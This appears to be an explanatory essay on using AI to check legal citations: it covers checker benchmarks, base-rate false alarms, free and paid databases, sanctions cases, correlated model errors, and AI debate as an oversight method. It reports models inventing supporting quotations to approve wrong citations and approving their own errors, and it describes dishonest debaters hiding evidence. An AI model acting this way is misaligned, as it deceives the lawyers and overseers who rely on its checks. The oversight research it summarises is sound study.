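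The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, and could read the decisions in full. Most had up to 30 steps for each passage and kept a running record of which items were correct, faulty or undecided. The test used 390 passages, and half of the passages in the collection had no more than two citations.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the faults, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Without search tools, it found 58.2% of the faults. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found 62.8% when running the Opus 4.8 model, and 76.1% of its flags were right. For every 100 faults present, GPT-5 would raise about 123 false alarms and Claude Code about 20. A law firm with junior staff to examine the flags might prefer GPT-5, while someone working alone might get more out of Claude Code.

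The table shows the share of each kind of fault that three of the systems found.

| Fault | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| **All faults (recall)** | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
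| **Share of flags that were right (precision)** | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations may overstate the checkers' ability, because a checker that knows the names of the real law reports can reject a citation to an imaginary one without searching. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also caught every mismatched name. That task is closer to the problem in *Varghese*, where the citation led to a real page.

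Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because the checkers couldn't see the right ones. For many decisions, only the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis have the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the decisions the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Thorough checking also took a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per passage and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. In about 40% of passages, it wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup. The longest brief that the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. At two citations per passage and the same pace, checking it would take over 7,500 steps. That would probably still cost less than a lawyer's time, but it requires far more computing than a quick question to a free chatbot.

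### Does the source support the claim?

A checker that has found the right decision still has to understand it. Two tests from 2026 measure understanding separately from access by giving AI models the text.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. The decisions supported a quarter of the claims, contradicted half and did not address the rest. Gemini 3 Flash classified 97% of the claims correctly, and the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, 81%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to extract the real examples on which they modelled their claims.

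On average, the models mistakenly accepted as supported 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the claims that the decision never addressed. Llama accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. A model can identify a contradiction by finding a conflicting passage, but it has to check the whole decision to establish that support is missing. The models did worst on claims that the court had discussed a precedent that the decision never mentioned, classifying only 72% correctly.

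Some accepted claims were true but not in the decision. One described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, and many models apparently added the description from their training. This error is harmless if the description is right, but a lawyer who cites a decision needs to know what it says.

Verma (2026) set a narrower task in *Is this Citation on Point?*. The models received the sentence that cited a case and, if the citation gave a page number, only that page of the decision. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, all 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the errors. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Even when set to reason at length, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in briefs.

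In one example, a court opinion quoted a casino case for the point that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma substituted a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it claimed the page expressly stated something that wasn't there. A hurried reader might find such a fabricated explanation more reassuring than a plain "yes".

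Instructing the models to look for the quoted words and the specific claim made them flag more citations, including valid ones. GPT-5.4's recall on court opinions in reasoning mode rose from 59.8% to 73.2%, but the share of valid citations it flagged also rose, from 13.1% to 19.5%. With the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of valid citations in court opinions, but it caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages.

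Citing the wrong page is often a minor fault, because the decision may support the claim on another page. Some of the substituted pages may also support the claim by chance, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time. His results therefore don't mean that models miss half of all serious misrepresentations. Stronger models released since these tests may do better, but progress was uneven among the models Verma tested. On wrong pages, GPT-5 did better than GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning.

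### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if fabrications are rare. If ten of 1,000 citations are invented, a checker that catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of genuine citations will flag nine fakes and about 50 genuine citations, so its precision is only about 15%. The next table applies the same checker to other mixes of citations.

| Fabricated citations per 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Genuine citations flagged | Precision |
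|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 225 | about 38 | 86% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty, far more than in ordinary briefs. Assuming each flag concerns a single citation, GPT-5 flagged about 40% of the sound citations and Claude Code about 6%. If only ten in 1,000 citations were faulty, GPT-5's precision would fall from 41% to about 2%, and Claude Code's from 76% to about 9%. These estimates are rough because a checker can flag the name, page number and quotation in one citation separately.

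*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested AI checkers on academic references and found large differences in how often they flagged genuine ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of faulty references and flagged 5.0% of genuine ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% and flagged 16.1%. If 2% of references were faulty, about 16% of Gemini's flags and about 10% of Claude's would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70.2% of genuine references, which would make its flags almost useless.

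GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references when it could search three databases, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned no results.

A two-stage system did much better. A conventional program first compared each reference with bibliographic databases and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system caught 99.0% of faulty references and flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. At the same 2% fault rate, about 35% of the references it flagged would be faulty. Kim and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

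A checker with low precision can still be useful. In the example with ten fakes, somebody who checks only the flagged citations has to examine 59 instead of 1,000. At three minutes each, that takes about three hours instead of 50 and misses one fake. But treating a flag as proof is dangerous, because an opponent who accused the other side over every flag would be wrong about five times in six. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of briefs with 20 genuine citations would get at least one false flag.

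A software error can produce the same effect. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, describes an automated audit of 4,863 citations. The first pass mistook temporary failures to reach a database for missing records, so it overcounted fabrications more than tenfold. About 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, were invented. Of the real citations, 15.9% led to papers that did not support the claim.

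### Free and paid databases

People who can't open a source can't tell a false alarm from a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automated lookups agreed with human judgments on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because the lookups couldn't distinguish nonexistent sources from sources missing from their databases.

The same problem affects American case law. Court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service has them all. In the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the citations, most of which used Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers. The test passages included 132 correct citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as faulty, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others by different means, such as finding another decision that cited the same case, and left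 33 undecided.

Suppose a brief has 20 citations, of which one is invented and two are genuine but missing from the free database. A free lookup finds no match for any of the three. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can confirm the two genuine ones in a few minutes and report the fake with confidence. Someone without a subscription might have to spend $300 to do the same, because commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search. Otherwise, that person can either say nothing or risk making two false accusations.

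This affects some lawyers too. Cheong and colleagues interviewed a private lawyer who takes on public defence work and cannot afford Westlaw, so they rely on a free database that comes with state bar membership.

Asking a chatbot to check citations from memory is a poor substitute for searching a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models to name, without searching, the cases that real court opinions had cited, and none scored above 7 out of 100. The test was severe, because other cases might have supported the same arguments. But when the models did badly on tasks that required them to name cases, nearly all of them gave a specific answer more than 94% of the time instead of admitting uncertainty. They did better at checking citations and cases put in front of them, but scores ranged from 40 to 96, so a litigant can't rely on a model's check without knowing how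 good that model is.

Cheap AI checking therefore seems to narrow the gap for invented cases, since free tools caught nearly all of them in LePhantomCite. It helps much less with wrong page numbers and obscure decisions, where the side with a paid database keeps its advantage. That advantage may grow, because a subscriber can run the same software on better sources. But paid legal AI products also make mistakes. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17–34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

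Public defence workers also face obstacles other than price. Most of those interviewed had not used AI professionally, and all of them worried about confidentiality. Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle to checking an opponent's citations, because the brief is often public and the checker needs no information about the client, but office rules may still forbid the software.

CanLII, a free database run by a nonprofit, has generally complete coverage of Canadian court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Yet self-represented litigants account for most of the Canadian decisions on fictitious cases. The database doesn't help filers who don't know they need to search it, but it lets opponents, clerks and judges settle most doubts about a recent case without paying.

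A court could also run one checker, with access to a paid database, on every brief and send the results to both sides. An opponent's wealth would then no longer determine whether anyone noticed an invented case, but the court and both parties would share the checker's blind spots.

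## When both sides rely on the same tools

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, for breach of contract in a dispute over legal fees. In November 2025 the city asked for judgment without a trial, in a brief citing a case that does not exist. Withers's lawyers cited two more in their reply. Another brief from the city, about a separate fee award, cited three more. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find any of the six, and in December she ordered all four lawyers in the case to supply copies and explain themselves.

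Judge Aycock sanctioned all four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi) in June 2026. She wrote that each of them first learned from her December order that their own side's papers cited invented cases. So neither side had warned the other, although either could have damaged the other's brief by looking up a few case names. Someone may have noticed and kept quiet, but the lawyers had not checked their own citations, so they probably had not checked their opponents' either.

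The two lawyers who drafted the briefs had to pay $2,500 and $3,500, and Aycock barred them from appearing in her court for two years. Their local colleagues, whose signatures were on briefs they had not reviewed, each had to pay $1,000 and leave the case. Aycock also cancelled a trial set for March, and both clients had to find new lawyers.

Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, used a drafting program called First Drafts, and Kathryn Williams, for the city, used research software from a designer in Houston. Judge Aycock did not identify the AI model behind either product, so the case doesn't show that the two sides used the same one. Even different models could have led to the same outcome, because nobody checked. Shared tools create a separate problem when both sides do check and both miss the same fake.

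### How checkers fail together

Suppose a lawyer runs a brief through an AI checker before filing it and corrects everything the checker flags. The only faults left are the ones the checker missed. If the opposing lawyer runs the same checker and it misses the same faults again, it will flag nothing, even if it normally catches 95% of faults. Both lawyers may feel reassured, even though the second check added no information.

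Different models can also miss the same faults if they have similar weaknesses. In *Noland*, three extra chatbots missed 21 fabricated quotations. They may have shared a weakness, or none of them may have looked up the cases.

Two people can make the same mistake without any AI if they search the same incomplete database. The tests with CourtListener showed that a gap in the database can make a real case look invented. The mistake they share is therefore usually flagging a real case as fake rather than overlooking a fake one.

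A database can also make a fake look real, because Westlaw and Lexis contain genuine decisions that mention invented cases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw puts a notice on such a decision within a day or two of adding it. The notice says that AI probably generated the citations and that they "are not attributable to the Court". Someone who sees an invented case's name in a list of results but doesn't open the decision won't see the notice.

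### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of fabrications. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss fakes independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The chance that both miss a given fake is

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each checker misses 20% of fakes, the results are:

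| Correlation (r) | Fakes that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

For checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this version to study pairs of AI models. It also points out that two checkers together can never miss more than the better one misses alone. An opponent's check can therefore be useless, but it can't make the first one worse unless people rely on it too much.

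Making the checkers more accurate can help more than making them less alike. If each misses 20% of fakes and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, halving the correlation reduces the share of fakes that both miss from 12% to 8%. Halving each checker's miss rate instead reduces it to 5.5%.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed 60% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

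Pairs of models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A law firm that bought both might overestimate how independently one could check the other.

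These percentages measure how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often they go wrong on the same questions. A checker that only labels citations real or fake can be wrong about a fake in just one way, by labeling it real, so r is the relevant figure.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure closer to r, which adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree by chance. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the basic score is 0.5. For two equally accurate checkers, this score equals r. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability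 that each model gave to every option.

They applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Better models might therefore add less protection than their individual scores suggest. If each checker's miss rate falls from 20% to 10% while r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of fakes that both miss falls only from 8.8% to 6.4%.

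Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On one set of 400 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

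*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task more like checking whether a decision supports a claim. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

The next table gives the correlations from both studies. The last column shows what each correlation would mean for two citation checkers that each missed 20% of fakes.

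| Models compared | Average error correlation | Fakes that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
| Five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 7% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |

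Kohli also worked out how much a whole panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation r, they carry about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. For the nine models this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. However many similar models join the panel, the number can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is a good score, but a lawyer who had nine programs approve a citation would probably expect better odds.

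Hard items could make any group of checkers fail together. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much the human readers disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in a different way, and the correlations between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on the other.

Similar training may partly explain correlated errors, but nobody has established the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports such errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Its suggested explanations include overly literal reading and marking conventions the judges hadn't been told about.

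None of these experiments measured how often two citation checkers miss the same fake. The figures could be lower for citations, especially if the checkers search different databases, or higher for misrepresentation, where models have to interpret the same difficult passage. Until somebody measures this, two AI checkers' lists are a poor basis for a capture-recapture estimate.

### When a model checks its own work

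A model checking its own answers is the extreme case of a shared tool. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six fairly small models that can interpret images. Each model answered questions about medical images and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its answers were correct. On average, the models approved 71% of their own wrong answers.

A model that approves almost everything would accept most of its own errors without favoring itself. The researchers therefore had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its mistakes were, they found that all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept about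 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they still repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues also let models revise their answers over five rounds of self-checking. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the model had approved them. No more than 5.9% ended up corrected.

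More specific questions worked better. The researchers had each model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that detail without knowing which answer was which. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had approved, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. For a citation, the equivalent might be to ask what the decision says on page 767 instead of whether the citation is correct.

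Evidence of favoritism is weaker for some other tasks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that many earlier studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. This objection is weaker for the medical experiment, in which every answer compared was wrong. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models had to decide whether to accept a correction to their own draft that a program had already verified, and they showed little or no bias against the correction.

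These results suggest that a model is most likely to defend its mistakes when no outside evidence settles the question. The lawyer in *Mata* sought this kind of judgment when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Debates between copies of one model have a related problem, because both copies may accept the same false claim.

### Paid legal tools also invent

Lawyers can buy AI products that search a legal database before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several of these products in 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*, the source of the 17–34% error rates that Cheong and colleagues cite. These rates include false statements and sources that don't support the answer, as well as invented cases. The products have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

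In *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom*, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and the AI assistant CoCounsel, advertises "over 95% accuracy" for professional legal AI. Even if that figure is right, a brief with 20 statements from such a tool would probably contain at least one error.

The clearest recent case involving a paid tool is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with 40 years' experience, was challenging a drug offender's sentence. A staff member uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief, and Howe spent six hours adding to it. The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that were not in the sources he cited.

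All the sources were real: the official commentary on sentencing and two decisions of the same court, *Washington* and *Anthony*. According to the brief, the court had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, but it had upheld one. Looking up the two decisions would have confirmed that they existed without revealing any of the faults. Howe admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The judges removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

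In other cases the source of the fake is disputed. Katherine Cervantes, a junior lawyer in California, said something went wrong when she copied material from Westlaw's AI tool. Her citation combined a real case name with a real case number from another state. The judge found her explanations inconsistent and could not tell where the error came from. Thomson Reuters told reporters that an internal review had found no evidence that its tools were responsible, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026).

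A New York lawyer named Lindsay suggested that AI features in Lexis had caused her fake citations. The judge called this "utterly devoid of evidence" (Spill, *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*). In Pennsylvania, a lawyer had to pay $4,000 for eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026).

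Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 entries in Charlotin's list that involve American lawyers name a tool. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. We can't tell from these numbers which tools produce fabrications most often, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each one. Lawyers also have a reason to blame a respected research product instead of a free chatbot.

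An opponent who subscribes to the same legal product as the filer may find it especially hard to spot faults like those in *Farris*. The experiments on self-checking give some reason to expect the product to be lenient if the opponent asks it to check a brief it wrote. No court case yet shows two sides failing in exactly this way.

### Using different models

The easiest remedy is to check the brief with a different model from the one that wrote it. This avoids a model's tendency to overlook its own errors, but models sold under different brand names can still make the same mistakes.

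Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether simple claims were true, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the correlation again fell, but this share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing an accurate pair matters more than choosing models from different families.

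A weak checker that makes different mistakes may help a little. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the small open models were wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had almost no correlation with the leading models' errors. If those figures applied to citations, and a leading model missed 8% of fakes while a small one missed 34%, about 3.6% of fakes would get past both, compared with about 4.8% for two leading models. The small model would probably also raise many more false alarms, which could easily cancel out the benefit.

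Courts and law firms can measure how often two checkers make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure this along with accuracy. A court could plant known faults in old briefs, run both programs on them and count the faults that neither catches. The result would be reliable only for faults like the planted ones.

Another test works without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. A checker could ask whether a decision supports a rule and, separately, whether it rejects the rule. But this test can't distinguish a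 model that confidently gets both questions the wrong way round from one that gets both right.

### Having a person read the sources

A person who reads a cited decision can notice that it is about something else. After Judge Aycock's order in *Withers*, Shauncey Ridgeway, one of Withers's two lawyers, had every citation in her side's earlier filings checked. The review found misstatements of the law in several other papers, including a false quotation, and one of the invented cases in a second filing. The judge had found none of these on her first reading.

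People share blind spots too. Kohli calculated the number of effective independent votes for human readers and got 5.79 on the task where the figure for the nine models was 2.18. The human readers were therefore more independent than the models, but not fully so. People also get tired when a brief cites many decisions.

The order of work also matters, because someone who sees an AI checker's approval before opening the decision may read the decision less carefully and miss the same errors the program missed. A court that wants an independent second opinion should have the clerk record a view before seeing the program's result, at least for the most important citations.

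### Checking against something outside the model

Comparing a brief with the official text of the decisions avoids most shared model errors. An ordinary program can check whether a quotation appears in a decision, and the result doesn't depend on how plausible the quotation sounds. This check would have exposed all three quotations in *Farris*.

Text comparison would not have exposed the false account of *Washington*, because the decision is real and someone has to understand it to spot the error. Suppose a collection of briefs contains 60 invented cases or quotations and 40 misrepresentations, and an AI checker misses 20% of each, or 20 faults in total. A perfect text comparison would catch the 12 missed inventions but none of the eight missed misrepresentations. A second AI checker with an error correlation of 0.5 would leave about 12 faults, but could catch some of both kinds. Text comparison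 and AI checking work better together than either does alone.

A program can also check the AI checker by requiring it to copy out the passage that supports a claim, then searching the decision for that passage. This would catch an error like the one Verma observed, in which GPT-5 approved a citation by quoting a sentence that wasn't on the page. A human reader can then focus on whether the passage supports the claim. But a real passage can still mislead if it comes from a dissenting judge or describes an argument the court rejected.

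The text used to check a citation has to come from a source that the filer and the model don't control. In *Mata*, the judge asked for copies of the missing opinions and received text that ChatGPT had also invented. The Sixth Circuit avoided this in *Farris* by ordering Howe to provide copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis. A clerk can also download the opinions without relying on the filer. Neither approach helps with an invented private conversation or laboratory result, because there is no official text to compare it with.

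Mathematics has a stricter kind of outside check. A formal proof checker, such as the program Lean, tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If an AI model writes a proof that relies on an invented theorem, the checker will reject it unless somebody has added that theorem as an assumption. Two sides can safely use the same checker because its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the proof or on how convincing the argument sounds.

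A proof checker can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If a model's formal version mistakenly defines "prime" to mean any odd number, the claim becomes trivial, because every even number greater than two is 1 plus another odd number. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. A person still has to read the definitions and confirm that they match the model's description of them.

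## AI debaters and critics as checkers

Nothing like a proof checker exists for most factual disputes. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to use one AI system to expose another's errors. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge, which can be a person or a weaker model.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one whose statements were more true and useful. The game is zero-sum and training rewards the winner, so if lies usually lose, both systems should learn to be honest. Unlike trial lawyers, the two systems can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

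The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Wigmore assumed much the same about cross-examination. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and they expect the result to depend on the setting.

### Settling one disputed point

Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers first, with Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to decide how long a passport takes, rather than compare beaches, prices and weather. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska.

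Debate saves the judge more time when a claim has many parts. Suppose a brief has 1,024 citations, 13 of them invented, and Alice claims that only 12 are. She has to say how many invented citations are in each half of the brief, and answers seven and five. Bob knows that the first half contains eight, so he challenges that number. Alice then divides the first half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single citation, which the judge looks up. At three minutes each, looking up all 1,024 would have taken about 51 hours.

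Irving and colleagues use this halving method to count prime numbers. They also draw a general result from computer science, that a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge checking a single system's answer could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The debate result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best reply.

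The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they show. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Their own experiment met this condition. Two game-playing programs saw a handwritten digit, and a third program, the judge, did not. One player named the correct digit and the other a false one. They took turns showing the judge pixels, which they could choose but not alter. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of debates when the players chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Part of the gain may come from the judge having to choose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed.

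When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player's success rate fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

### Two debaters or one adviser

The first experiments with language models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. The experiments are better evidence about the procedure than about what current systems can do.

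Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people stand in for capable future AI debaters. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long and argued over a question about it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could show short excerpts, which the software certified as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

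In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar stories with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers' software picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate lasted three rounds. The table shows how often judges in the two studies chose the right answer.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | One adviser | Debate |
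|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate was clearly better in three of the four rows, but the difference in the second row could be due to chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023, and over a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also a poor liar, which made a single dishonest adviser easier to catch. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

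Both teams examined the cases that judges got wrong. With a single adviser, the most common cause was a dishonest adviser withholding the passage that would have settled the question, which contributed to 52% of the errors in the first study and 74% in the second. In debates, the most common cause was the honest debater failing to use good evidence they had, which contributed to 46% and 67% of errors respectively. An opponent helps here mainly by presenting what the other side leaves out, so a better opponent should help more. In the second study, making debaters more persuasive did raise the judges' accuracy, while making single advisers more persuasive lowered it.

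Michael and colleagues also considered an inquisitorial alternative, in which an AI system investigates neutrally, as a European judge is supposed to. But somebody would first have to train the system to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. This objection is weaker for narrow jobs such as searching a text for a quotation, which a program can do without being trained to seek the truth.

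### What the quotation checker contributes

Both studies relied on such a program. Khan and colleagues' version labelled quotations that exactly matched the story as verified and all others as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones.

The program labels invented quotations whether or not anybody objects to them, and it was used with single advisers as well as debaters. With human judges, debate's ten-point advantage over a single adviser therefore shows what an opponent adds once those quotations are labelled. It provides little evidence of how well an opponent would catch them without the program.

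Khan and colleagues came closer to this question by changing what the AI judge could see. Judges were less accurate without quotations, whether they heard from debaters or a single adviser, because whoever had the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only quotations did better than those who saw both quotations and arguments, so the arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. But nobody tested debaters who could quote freely with no program to check their quotations.

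Suppose the debaters are arguing without the program about whether a captain sold his ship. One quotes a line in which he signs the bill of sale, the other quotes a line in which he refuses, and each accuses the other of making it up. A judge who can't open the story has two incompatible quotations and two accusations, all equally easy to produce, and may do no better than chance. Khan and colleagues expect a dishonest debater in this position to invent a whole alternative plot. With the program, the false line fails the check even if the honest debater never mentions it.

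In these experiments, therefore, the program provides most of the protection against invented quotations. The opponent mainly protects against real quotations that mislead, by supplying the rest of the passage or another passage that contradicts it. Similarly, in *Farris*, a text search would have exposed the false quotations but not the false account of a real decision.

A small amount of checking can support many unchecked claims. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues describe, two people, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal only one pixel. If Alice lies that a certain point is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge has reason to believe her. Similarly, an opponent who can open a source at any time makes claims about unopened sources more trustworthy, provided the opponent would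 really look.

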